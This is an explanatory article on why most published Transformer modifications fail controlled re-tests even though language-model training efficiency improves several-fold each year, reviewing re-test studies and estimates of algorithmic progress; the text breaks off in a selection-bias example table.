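# Why most machine learning ideas fail while training efficiency keeps improving fast

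## Why failed ideas and fast progress seem to conflict

In machine learning, programs improve at a task by learning from examples. Most current systems are neural networks, which are functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the long calculation that sets these parameters to useful values. The dominant kind of network for language is the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Other researchers have since proposed many changes to it, usually with an experiment in which the changed version beats the original.

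Most individual ideas bring little improvement when retested, yet the field as a whole improves quickly, and these two findings are hard to reconcile at first. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 proposed changes in one codebase, trained them all in the same way, and saw no meaningful improvement from most of them. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes, and only two were significantly better than the unmodified model after correction for the number of tests. For the field as a whole, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimate from models of 2012 to 2023 that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every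 eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year.

Most machine learning ideas fail, yet the field cuts its training costs by almost two-thirds every year. Much of the apparent conflict between these facts disappears once the terms are defined precisely.

### What a training run is and how researchers score it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation, which Ho and colleagues also use, is six operations per parameter for every token of training text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The smaller models of Zhao and colleagues have 1.2 billion parameters and were trained on about 23 billion tokens, so each took roughly 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP to train.

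During training, a language model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token. No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is not fully predictable. The part of the loss that training cannot remove is called the irreducible loss, and the rest is the reducible loss.

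Loss is convenient but doesn't directly measure how well a model does what people want, so researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Zhao and colleagues average the scores on twelve benchmarks, including tests of common sense, reading comprehension and school science.

A training run also needs a recipe, which is everything that defines the run apart from its size and data. The recipe includes the architecture (how the network's parts fit together), the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters after each batch of text), the schedule for the size of those updates, and smaller settings. A change that looks good under one recipe can look useless under another, and a researcher who tunes the new method carefully and the old one carelessly will measure a gain that comes from the tuning. A controlled test prevents this uneven tuning by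 comparing an idea with a baseline under the same data, compute and recipe. An ablation is a similar test that starts from a finished system and removes or reverts one component to measure its contribution.

Even a controlled test is noisy. A model starts training from random parameter values and sees the text in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. Zhao and colleagues trained their unmodified model three times, changing only the seed, and got average benchmark scores of 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 out of 100. They estimate that any claimed gain below about half a point falls within this variation, called the noise floor.

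An idea succeeds here if it beats the baseline by more than the noise floor. Failures therefore include changes that break the model, changes that do nothing, and changes whose real benefit is too small to detect.

### Compute-equivalent gain as a shift of the scaling curve

If researchers train the same kind of model at many sizes and plot the loss against training compute, the points fall on a smooth declining curve. The formula for it is a scaling law:

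> loss = irreducible loss + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, A is a constant, and the exponent α determines how fast the reducible loss falls as compute grows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted this form to small, modern Transformers and got an irreducible loss of about 1.9, A = 86.2 and α = 0.093. The formula gives a loss of about 4.70 at 10^16 FLOP and about 4.16 with ten times as much compute. The curve is very flat, which is the main reason training is so expensive.

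Suppose someone finds a better method whose curve has the same shape as the old one but lies to its left by a factor of two. The old method needs 10^17 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.16, and the new one needs 5 × 10^16. The horizontal distance between the curves is the compute-equivalent gain, which is 2× here because the old method would need twice the compute to match the new one. Gundlach and colleagues write the gain at compute C as f(C), meaning that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. A post in the Gradient Updates newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, explains the same idea through "effective compute", the gain multiplied by the compute used. A run of 10^17 FLOP with the better method has an effective compute of 2 × 10^17 FLOP.

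Improvements are measured by the compute saved in reaching the same loss, rather than by the drop in loss, mainly because a drop in loss has no natural scale. In the example, with an equal budget of 10^17 FLOP, the better method reaches a loss of about 4.02 and the old one 4.16, and it is hard to say whether a difference of 0.14 is large. Halving the compute has an obvious meaning, and the saving can be expressed as a cost in money.

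But the flat curve makes small improvements hard to detect. A change with a compute-equivalent gain of 5% would lower that loss of 4.16 by only about 0.01. When Narang and colleagues trained their baseline five times, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.005. The two set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the effect of a 5% compute gain is not much larger than the variation between seeds. The effect is even harder to detect at larger budgets, because less reducible loss remains.

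Measured progress can also depend on how it is defined. The blog post *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that the result can change with the benchmark and the fixed level of performance. In one study of image recognition, the estimated time for the required compute to halve varied by up to a factor of ten with the chosen level. The post also distinguishes two questions that people often confuse, which are how much more compute the methods of 2020 would need to match a model of 2024, and how much less the methods of 2024 would need to match a model of 2020. The answers agree if the two scaling curves are parallel, but if the newer curve is steeper, the gap widens with compute and the comparison at the 2024 model's level gives the larger number.

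Efficiency progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, whatever the cause. The literature often calls this "algorithmic progress", which is slightly misleading because better training data also reduces the compute needed and is not an algorithm.

### From single ideas to a yearly rate

Gains from separate improvements multiply, at least in the simplest picture. A change worth 2× and another worth 3× make 6× together. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so one can write the year's progress as

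> yearly log gain = ideas tested × success rate × mean log gain of a winner × share of that gain kept when winners are combined

In a hypothetical year, researchers test 1,000 ideas, 2% of them succeed, and each success raises training efficiency by 5%. If the gains combine perfectly, the 20 successes multiply efficiency by 1.05^20, or about 2.65. The compute needed for a given result falls by more than 60%, even though 980 of the 1,000 ideas failed.

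Winners usually don't combine perfectly. Two changes may fix the same weakness, leaving the second with little left to improve. In one comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, the individual gains multiplied to 21.7×, but the changes together delivered 7.9×, about two-thirds of the log gain. If the hypothetical year also loses a third, its log gain drops to 0.65 and its yearly gain to about 1.9×. The field would then need 32 winners instead of 20 to reach the roughly 2.8× that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies, and about 97% of its ideas could still fail.

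The two findings at the start of this section therefore do not contradict each other. A high failure rate limits only one term of the product, and the other terms may or may not make up for it. With the same 2% success rate and the same 5% gain per winner, a field that tested only 100 ideas a year would improve by only about 10% a year. The number of ideas tested is probably the hardest term to estimate, since failed ideas are seldom published. The controlled re-tests don't directly give the success rate either, since Zhao and colleagues say that their set of changes is neither complete nor a random sample.

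The mean gain per winner also doesn't show how evenly the gains are spread. If the twenty equal winners were replaced by nineteen that bring 2% each and one that brings 80%, the product would be about 2.6×, almost the same as before. But that one idea would account for some 60% of the year's log gain, and a year without it would yield less than 1.5×. The formula fits both cases equally well, yet someone who wanted to speed up the work would fund many cheap tests in the first case and long shots in the second.

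So the dispute is over which term accounts for the growth. It is also over whether the formula has the right terms, because it leaves out two things.

The formula treats each gain as scale-invariant, meaning it is the same at every compute level. This amounts to assuming parallel scaling curves. A scale-dependent gain changes with compute and usually grows. Suppose a change is worth 2× at 10^20 FLOP and 3× at 10^21. A laboratory that adopts it at the smaller budget and then moves to the larger one will see its advantage over the old method rise by half without any new idea. If the laboratory tested no ideas that year, the formula would predict no progress. A re-test at 10^20 FLOP alone would likewise record only the 2× gain.

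Controlled tests also leave out improvements in data, because both sides train on the same text. Historical estimates compare whole models, each trained on whatever data its makers had, and Ho and colleagues state that their method cannot separate better data from better use of data. Some of the threefold yearly fall may therefore come from better data.

There are four competing explanations for how training efficiency can improve fast when most ideas fail. The first is that nearly all ideas fail, but a few rare successes are large enough to produce the fast average improvement. The Transformer is the standard example. The second, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) discusses, is that some changes help more with more compute, so growing budgets increase the measured gain from ideas the field already has. The third is that researchers test so many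 ideas that gains of a few percent each, many too small for a public re-test to detect, multiply into a large one. The fourth is that most of the improvement comes from larger and better-filtered training text, and Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) offers experimental evidence for this.

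## How many published ideas survive a controlled test

Most of the evidence on how often published ideas succeed comes from two re-tests. Narang and colleagues tested ideas proposed by 2021, and Zhao and colleagues mostly tested later ones.

### The 2021 test with 223 million parameters

Narang and colleagues used the design of T5, a Google language model, with 223 million parameters. They trained every variant on about 34 billion tokens of web text and measured its loss on text held back from training. They then trained the models further on SuperGLUE (a set of language-understanding tests), article summaries and factual questions. They also trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German. They kept the settings fixed for nearly all variants and, where possible, matched the baseline's parameter count or number of operations.

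Their results table has 51 variants because several ideas appear in more than one version. They set no formal threshold for a gain and highlighted every score better than the baseline's. Fifteen variants (29%) finished with a lower loss than the baseline, but two of those were lower by less than 0.01, a difference the random seed alone could produce. Only six (12%) beat the baseline on the loss and on all four tasks.

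Those six cover three ideas. Three are versions of a gated activation function, in which a layer multiplies two transformed copies of its input. One is RMS normalisation, a simpler way to keep the numbers inside the network at a steady size. The other two are forms of mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network.

Narang and colleagues found that the changes that helped were mostly of three kinds: minor changes, such as a new activation function; changes that made the model slower or gave it more parameters; and changes, including mixture of experts, that came from the codebase used for the tests. They suggest that gains may depend heavily on implementation details. But selection could produce the same pattern, since inventors who worked in that codebase had probably already compared their ideas with a very similar baseline and would have dropped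 the ones that lost. Coding errors are a less likely cause. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

The few ideas that succeeded have lasted. The baseline of Zhao and colleagues already includes RMS normalisation and SwiGLU, a gated activation function. Ideas that work well enough become part of the standard model, and later ideas have to improve on it, so a success rate is always relative to the baseline of its time.

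### Nineteen newer changes at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues refer to 20 modifications, but one row of their results table is the unmodified baseline, and they correct for 19 tests. Three of the 19 modifications are combinations of components.

Every 1.2B model's training compute was within 0.13% of the baseline's. Zhao and colleagues took each method's specific settings from its original paper and tuned nothing else. The three baseline runs averaged 48.29 points on the twelve benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Zhao and colleagues report each gain as a multiple of that standard deviation.

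Ten of the changes alter attention, the Transformer's central operation, which updates the representation of each token with a weighted average of information from the tokens before it. The softmax function turns raw relevance scores into these weights, which are positive and add up to one. The table shows Zhao and colleagues' results in accuracy points.

| Change | What it does | Gain at 1.2B | In standard deviations | Gain at 3B |
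|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | sets below-average attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +4.5 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | normalises before attention but after the feed-forward step | +0.67 | +3.2 | training failed |
| QK-Norm | normalises the vectors that attention compares | +0.53 | +2.5 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | normalises before and after every step | +0.51 | +2.5 | +0.99 |
| ReLU² | uses a squared, ungated activation function | +0.49 | +2.4 | +0.93 |
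| Selective Attention | learns to mask distracting tokens | +0.45 | +2.2 | +1.07 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | combines QK-Norm with another gated activation | +0.34 | +1.6 | +1.69 |
| Gated + QK-Norm | adds a gate to the output of attention | +0.26 | +1.2 | not run |
| Softmax-Cap | limits extreme relevance scores | +0.25 | +1.2 | not run |
| Selective + QK-Norm | combines the two | +0.23 | +1.1 | +1.18 |
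| Value-Residual | passes first-layer attention values to later layers | +0.17 | +0.8 | not run |
| GeGLU | swaps one gated activation for another | +0.05 | +0.2 | not run |
| DenseFormer | learns fixed weights for combining earlier layers | −0.20 | −1.0 | not run |
| Diff-Attn | subtracts one set of attention weights from another | −0.50 | −2.5 | not run |
| LayerScale | learns a scale for each layer's output | −0.91 | −4.4 | not run |
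| HyperConnections | runs parallel streams between layers | −2.03 | −9.8 | training failed |
| Attention Residuals | applies attention to the outputs of earlier layers | −6.11 | −29.5 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | scales relevance scores with text length | −6.21 | −29.9 | training failed |
| Sigmoid Attention | weights each earlier token independently | −16.12 | −77.7 | −18.03 |

Six changes beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, the usual 5% threshold for a single comparison. But if all 19 changes were useless, at least one would still have a 62% chance of crossing that threshold in either direction. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each result needs a p-value below about 0.26%, or a gain of roughly three standard deviations. Only Softpick and HybridNorm pass this stricter threshold.

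The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, so it misses many real effects. If none of the 19 changes did anything, we would expect fewer than one to score at least two standard deviations above the baseline, but six did. Several of the four gains it rejected are therefore probably real. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a milder correction, allows about 5% of the findings to be false and also keeps QK-Norm, Sandwich Norm and ReLU².

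But all these calculations depend on a standard deviation from only three runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the measured one. Zhao and colleagues also contradict themselves on whether the seed changed the order of the training text, and if it did not, their noise floor is too low. Softmax-Cap's limit almost never takes effect at this text length, yet its model scored a quarter of a point above the baseline, which hints at the size of the real noise.

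Only QK-Norm and Softpick have three runs each. Comparing the three Softpick runs with the three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying by 19 to correct for multiple comparisons gives 0.10, which would be above the 5% threshold. So even the best-supported winner passes or fails depending on which test is used.

HybridNorm failed to train at the 3B size with all three seeds, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500, shortly after the learning rate peaked. Softpick is therefore the only change that passes the Bonferroni correction and also trains at 3B. All seven of the promising changes that finished training at 3B beat the baseline, by 0.93 to 1.69 points. However, Zhao and colleagues trained the 3B baseline only once, and an unlucky baseline run would make all seven look better. The ranking among the changes also shifted at 3B. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and QK-Norm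 with GeGLU rose from seventh to first.

| Definition of success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues: lower final loss | 15 of 51 | 29% |
| Narang and colleagues: lower loss and better on all four tasks | 6 of 51 | 12% |
| Zhao and colleagues: any score above the baseline at 1.2B | 12 of 19 | 63% |
| Zhao and colleagues: more than two standard deviations above | 6 of 19 | 32% |
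| Zhao and colleagues: passes Benjamini–Hochberg | 5 of 19 | 26% |
| Zhao and colleagues: passes Bonferroni | 2 of 19 | 11% |
| Zhao and colleagues: passes Bonferroni and trains at 3B | 1 of 19 | 5% |

The same 19 changes give a success rate from 5% to 63%, depending on how success is defined. The definition affects any estimate of yearly progress, because a looser one adds winners with smaller gains. The six nominal winners gained 3.6 points in total, and the two that pass the Bonferroni correction account for only 1.6 of those. An estimate that combines the 11% success rate with the average gain of those two would leave out more than half of the improvement the study measured.

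### Why loss and benchmark scores can disagree

Most of the changes ranked similarly on loss and on benchmarks, but two were close to the baseline on loss and did worse on benchmarks. Sigmoid Attention's loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its accuracy was 16 points lower. SSMax's loss was 3.0% higher and its accuracy was 6 points lower.

The loss is an average over all tokens, and a model can predict many of them from the few words before them. Only a small share depends on finding one particular word much earlier in the text. Softmax suits this because its weights must add up to one, so a high weight on one token takes weight from the others. Sigmoid Attention drops that constraint and spreads its weights more widely. Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 42% to almost zero with Sigmoid Attention.

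This explanation is plausible but doesn't account for all the numbers. Zhao and colleagues report that the other eleven benchmarks each fell by 3 to 8 points. Together with the loss on LAMBADA, that would lower the average by 6 to 11 points, but the reported drop is 16. They also report that SSMax lost 1.4 to 2.5 points on nearly every task, but its average fell by 6.2. Either the descriptions or the averages must be wrong, so the exact size of the disagreement is uncertain.

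Text length may also explain part of the drop. Sigmoid Attention divides its weights by the sequence length, and SSMax multiplies its relevance scores by the logarithm of that length. Training used sequences of 1,024 tokens, while many benchmark questions are far shorter, so both methods may have operated at a different scale in the benchmarks than in training. A loss measured on full-length sequences would not show this. Scoring both models on questions padded to the training length would show how much of the drop comes from the difference in length.

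Narang and colleagues found similar cases in 2021. Transparent attention, which changes the connections between layers, raised their model's loss by only 2% but cut its SuperGLUE score from 71.7 to 54.3. Across all their variants, the rank correlation between loss and task scores was between 0.69 and 0.87. Loss therefore predicts task performance well for most changes but very badly for a few. Since compute-equivalent gains usually compare losses, a change can appear to do little harm by that measure and still make the model less useful.

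### How a fair test can reject a good idea

The two baselines give a rough way to convert the noise floor into compute. The 3B baseline used about 2.5 times the compute of the 1.2B baseline and scored 1.6 points higher. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, a noise floor of half a point corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.3×, and the Bonferroni threshold to about 1.4×. A change that saves a fifth of the training compute would therefore usually count as a failure. These estimates are rough because they rest on a single 3B run, and they are probably a little high because making a model bigger without giving it more text is an inefficient way to use compute. Still, the test is far too coarse to detect the gains of a few percent that a laboratory might collect one after another.

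The fixed recipe also favours the baseline. Researchers have spent years refining the standard settings for the standard architecture, and a new component may need a different learning rate or a longer warm-up. HybridNorm may well need such a change, because its 3B runs failed just after the learning rate peaked. Zhao and colleagues accept that a different recipe might make it work, but they kept the recipe fixed to avoid tuning some components more than others.

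Narang and colleagues tested this objection on one idea, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. With standard settings, its loss after an eighth of the usual training was 2.40, against 2.18 for the baseline. They tried 25 configurations, of which only two improved on the starting point, and the best reached 2.265. They conclude that tuning is difficult and that a really useful change should work without much of it. But tuning closed about 60% of the gap to the baseline, partly by making the model slightly larger. Many of their other variants started much closer to the baseline and would have beaten it with an improvement of that size, unless tuning helped the baseline too.

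The choice of ideas affects the rate less predictably. Zhao and colleagues required a published result at 500 million parameters or more, and either public code or enough detail to rebuild the method. They also added four changes to make the mix of categories resemble that of the 2021 study. Three of these (HybridNorm, Sandwich Norm and ReLU²) are among the six nominal winners. Without the four additions, the nominal rate would be 3 of 15, or 20%, and only Softpick would remain significant after Bonferroni correction. An equally reasonable list of ideas could therefore give a substantially different result.

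### Attention Residuals as a possible missed winner

Attention Residuals is the rejected idea with the most evidence in its favour. In a standard Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, which the next layer reads. In *Attention Residuals*, the Kimi Team (2026) at the Chinese company Moonshot AI replaced this total with a weighted average of the earlier layers' outputs, with learned weights that vary by token. To reduce overhead, a second version sums the outputs within about eight blocks of layers, then applies attention across the blocks. The team reports that this version matches a baseline trained with 1.25× the compute. They also used it in a mixture-of-experts model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, and report improvements on every task they evaluated.

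Zhao and colleagues found the opposite, with a 13% higher loss and a 6-point drop. Insufficient sensitivity cannot explain this result, because the change made the model much worse. The 3B model with Attention Residuals scored 43.2, well below the 1.2B baseline.

Other groups have since obtained gains with Attention Residuals. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, compared the method with the standard design at four model sizes and measured an average compute-equivalent gain of 1.35×. It raised the average score on twelve benchmarks from 37.5 to 41.8 for a model with 18 billion parameters, and from 44.6 to 49.4 for one with 28 billion. They were promoting their own extension of the method, so they had little reason to exaggerate the gain of the original. They also report that Moonshot used Attention Residuals in its trillion-parameter model Kimi K3. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*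 (2026) describes another large model that uses the block version.

Scale, the explanation Zhao and colleagues prefer, doesn't fit this case very well, although some ideas do lose in small models and win in large ones. Qin and colleagues also saw a lower loss in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 layers, fewer than the 24 layers of the 1.2B model. However, the mixture-of-experts model had 10 billion parameters in total, and its use of experts may itself matter.

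Differences in implementation look more likely. Zhao and colleagues say their code matches the original line by line, but their printed formula divides the relevance scores by the square root of the layer width, and the Kimi Team's does not. At 1.2B, the learned vectors would have to be about 45 times larger to offset this division and favour one layer over another as strongly, so the model may have stayed close to a plain average of all layers.

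Another re-implementation shows how much such details matter. In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) built a version that applies attention to the running totals after each layer, whereas the Kimi Team's formula uses each layer's separate output. Their version had a lower loss than the baseline at 220 and 533 million parameters but a higher loss at 1 billion and 7.6 billion. When they switched to the separate outputs and added the result to the ordinary running total, the loss fell below the baseline at all four sizes. Testing only the first version would have suggested that the idea fails in larger models.

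The result for HyperConnections has a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues tested a reduced form with two streams, because their code did not give the module access to each layer's input, where the full method mixes the streams. The reduced form lost 2 points at 1.2B and failed to train at 3B. Qin and colleagues measured a compute-equivalent gain of 1.30× for a stabilised version of the full method, which DeepSeek used in its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

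Both ideas probably work, even though the versions Zhao and colleagues built failed fair tests. Counting them as successes would raise the Bonferroni rate from 2 of 19 to 4 of 19, or about 21%. That is probably too high as a corrected rate, because it reconsiders failures that later work contradicts without rechecking the successes. HybridNorm in particular has only one completed run behind its gain.

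## How yearly efficiency gains are estimated in vision and language

Controlled tests measure one idea at a time, so researchers estimate the yearly rate for the whole field by comparing finished models from different years. They either fix a level of performance and track the least compute needed to reach it, or fit a formula to many models of different sizes and dates to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time.

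### Fixing a level of performance

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took their fixed level of performance from AlexNet, the network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. They trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images.

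They then trained well-known later networks on the same photographs and recorded how many epochs, or full passes through the training set, each needed to match AlexNet. Compute is the number of operations per image, times images per epoch, times epochs. AlexNet took 90 epochs. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, took four, and each of its epochs needed about half as many operations, so it matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute. Earlier networks reduced compute less. GoogLeNet (2014) used 4.3 times less than AlexNet, because it needed 11 times fewer epochs but 2.6 times as many operations in each.

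The required compute fell 44× in seven years, which is a halving about every 16 months, or a 1.7× reduction each year. Every network learned from the same images, so none of this gain comes from better data.

Small choices in the set-up changed the measured gain a lot. AlexNet had reached 78.8% by epoch 62, and if its training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. The learning-rate schedule mattered even more. With the standard schedule, many networks matched AlexNet at exactly epoch 31, when the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its previous value. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule so that networks learned faster early on, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four, as much as some new architectures did.

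Hernandez and Brown think 44× is an underestimate. Most later networks were designed for high final accuracy, so their designers never tuned them to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly. The method also leaves out the gain from AlexNet, since nobody knows how much compute 2011 methods would have needed to match it.

The rate also differed between tasks. The compute needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger image network, halved every 17 months, almost the same rate as for AlexNet. In machine translation, the 2017 Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a system from three years earlier, so the requirement halved every six months. Hernandez and Brown found even faster gains in the games Go and Dota, but each came from a single research group improving its own system over a year or less.

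### Fitting a scaling law with a time trend

The fixed-level method uses only the few models that set a new record for low compute. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, wanted to use all the others too. They started from a dataset of 124 image-recognition models with their published ImageNet accuracy, training compute, number of training images and year. They left out re-implementations and took at most three models from each paper. Then they fitted this formula:

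> accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)
>
> C = a₁ + a_year × (year − 2012) + a_compute × ln(compute)
>
> D = b₁ + b_year × (year − 2012) + b_data × ln(number of images)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. C is the effective compute and D is the effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either limits the accuracy.

In the fitted formula, each year adds 0.159 to C, and multiplying the compute by e (about 2.72) adds 0.154. A year of progress therefore has the same effect as multiplying the compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. To measure the uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data. The required compute halved every 9 months on average, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 25 months. That is a gain of about 2.5× a year, with an interval from 1.4× to 10×.

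Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their halving time is little more than half of the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low threshold, and low thresholds make progress look slower. Their own estimates at several levels of top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the single best guess is right, don't support this very well. At 60%, close to AlexNet's roughly 63%, the halving time was 7.7 months, already about half of what Hernandez and Brown found. It was 6.7 months at 80% and 5.4 months at 84%. It dropped sharply only at 88%, to 0.7 months, but very few models had reached that accuracy.

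Their other reason is that re-implemented old networks benefit from modern software libraries. But a faster library does not change how many operations a network needs, so this matters only where Erdil and Besiroglu inferred the compute from the training time. Training recipes probably explain more of the difference between the two studies. Hernandez and Brown trained all their networks in nearly the same way, so their estimate mostly leaves out gains from better recipes. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate includes those gains because each published model has its own recipe.

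Ho and colleagues applied the fitting method to language. They gathered about 410 models from 226 papers, of which 231 had all the information they needed. They measured performance by the loss on two sets of Wikipedia text and on the Penn Treebank, an older standard test. Their formula has one term for the number of parameters N and one for the number of training tokens D, and both shrink with time t in years:

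> loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_year × t)

The fit gave α = 0.068 and α_year = 0.004, so a year of progress has the same effect as using e^(0.004/0.068), or 1.06, times as many parameters. It also gave β = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036, so a year has the same effect as using e^(0.036/0.040), or about 2.5, times as much data. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two gains multiply to about 2.6× a year. After resampling, the median halving time was 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which corresponds to a gain of 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×).

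The combined effect of the two yearly terms is more reliable than either term alone. Neither differs significantly from zero, but in the resamples one rises whenever the other falls, so their combined effect stays positive. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a median of 7.8 months. As a check, they also used the fixed-level method, which gave 6 to 15 months, depending on the reference model. In 2026, Epoch AI reported a recalculation with updated data that kept the central estimate of 3× a year but widened the 95% interval to 1.5× to 64×.

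Ho and colleagues also warn against extending the trend too far. The trend implies a total gain of about 22,000× from 2014 to 2023, but they found no pair of models in their data with a gain of even 10,000×. The formula assumes the same yearly gain at every compute level, which may be wrong. Part of the measured gain comes from letting models read longer passages. By a rough calculation, the yearly reduction in loss from longer passages was 10% to 60% of the reduction from algorithmic progress.

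### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Ho and colleagues studied only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text. Since then, developers have put much more effort into post-training, which teaches the pre-trained model to follow instructions or reason through problems. They also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Both methods can raise a model's benchmark scores while adding little to the compute used to train that model, so newer estimates of efficiency gains depend heavily on whether they include these methods.

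*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell among models from 2023 to 2025. It uses compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, it draws a line through the models that reached the level with less compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16× a year on the median line, and almost 60× a year on an average that gives more weight to the levels MIRI trusts more.

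The lines range from 2× a year at a score of 50 to 30,000× a year at a score of 45. The line for 45 covers less than seven months and accounts for almost a third of the weighted average. Without it, the average would be about 25× a year instead of almost 60×, so the median is the better summary. MIRI forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

These figures measure catch-up, meaning how quickly others can match a developer's score with far fewer resources. They don't measure how fast the best possible model improves at a given training budget. Catch-up may well be faster, because followers know that the result is possible and can train on the leader's outputs.

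Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. To better track progress at the frontier, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assumed that a model's score depends only on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimated both from the scores. On this scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

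Comparing models of different sizes within the same family gives an estimate of how much compute raises capability on this scale. Meta's Llama models suit this comparison because models in each generation share a recipe and data. Multiplying compute by e raised capability by an average of 0.168 over three generations. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, capability at equal compute rose by 0.297 a year. One year of progress was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

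The weak point of this estimate is the slope of 0.168, which comes from twelve models. Using the slope from Llama 2 alone would give 4× a year, and using the one from Llama 3.1 would give 20×. Across the model families and their confidence intervals, the estimates range from 1× to 50×. Ho, Denain and colleagues also tracked the models with the best performance for their compute, instead of the most capable ones, and got about 9× a year.

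In the 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the first author of both language studies, gave a personal best guess that efficiency improves 10× a year across all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Ho treats this as a loose judgement, and no formal calculation supports it.

| Source | Models | Method | Yearly gain | Range | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
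| Hernandez and Brown | images, 2012–2019 | fixed level | 1.7× | none given | architecture and some settings, same data for all |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | images, from 2012 | fitted formula | 2.5× | 1.4×–10× | architecture and recipe, amount of data counted separately |
| Ho and colleagues | language, 2012–2023 | fitted formula | 2.7× | 1.8×–6.3×, later 1.5×–64× | pre-training methods and data quality |
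| MIRI | language, 2023–2025 | fixed levels | 16× (median) | 2×–30,000× across levels | also post-training and distillation |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | language, recent | benchmark scale and compute slope | 6× | 1×–50× | data and some post-training, no distilled models |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | language, current | judgement | 10× | 2×–50× | all training |

The ranges in the table are not directly comparable because some are confidence intervals, one is a personal judgement, and one shows only how much the separate lines differ. The later estimates also include more kinds of improvement, so faster progress probably isn't the only reason they are higher.

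Some of the estimated efficiency gains come from compute that outsiders can't see. Developers publish little about their post-training compute, so a score that rises through heavy post-training can seem to have needed almost no extra compute. Distillation also hides compute, because the usual figures leave out the training of the larger model that the smaller one learns from. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Distillation helps anyone who already has the larger model, but it doesn't help a developer trying to build the most capable model yet.

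### How the choice of run size can bias the trend

The fitted formulas all assume that everyone who trains a model in the same year has equally good methods, which is clearly false. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed that the assumption can distort the estimated yearly rate if the quality of a laboratory's methods is related to the size of its training runs.

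Suppose that each doubling of effective compute adds one point to a model's score, and that every lab's methods become twice as efficient each year. Suppose also that lab A has better methods than lab B but trains smaller models.

| | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, year 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Lab B, year 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Lab A, year 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
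| Lab B, year 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

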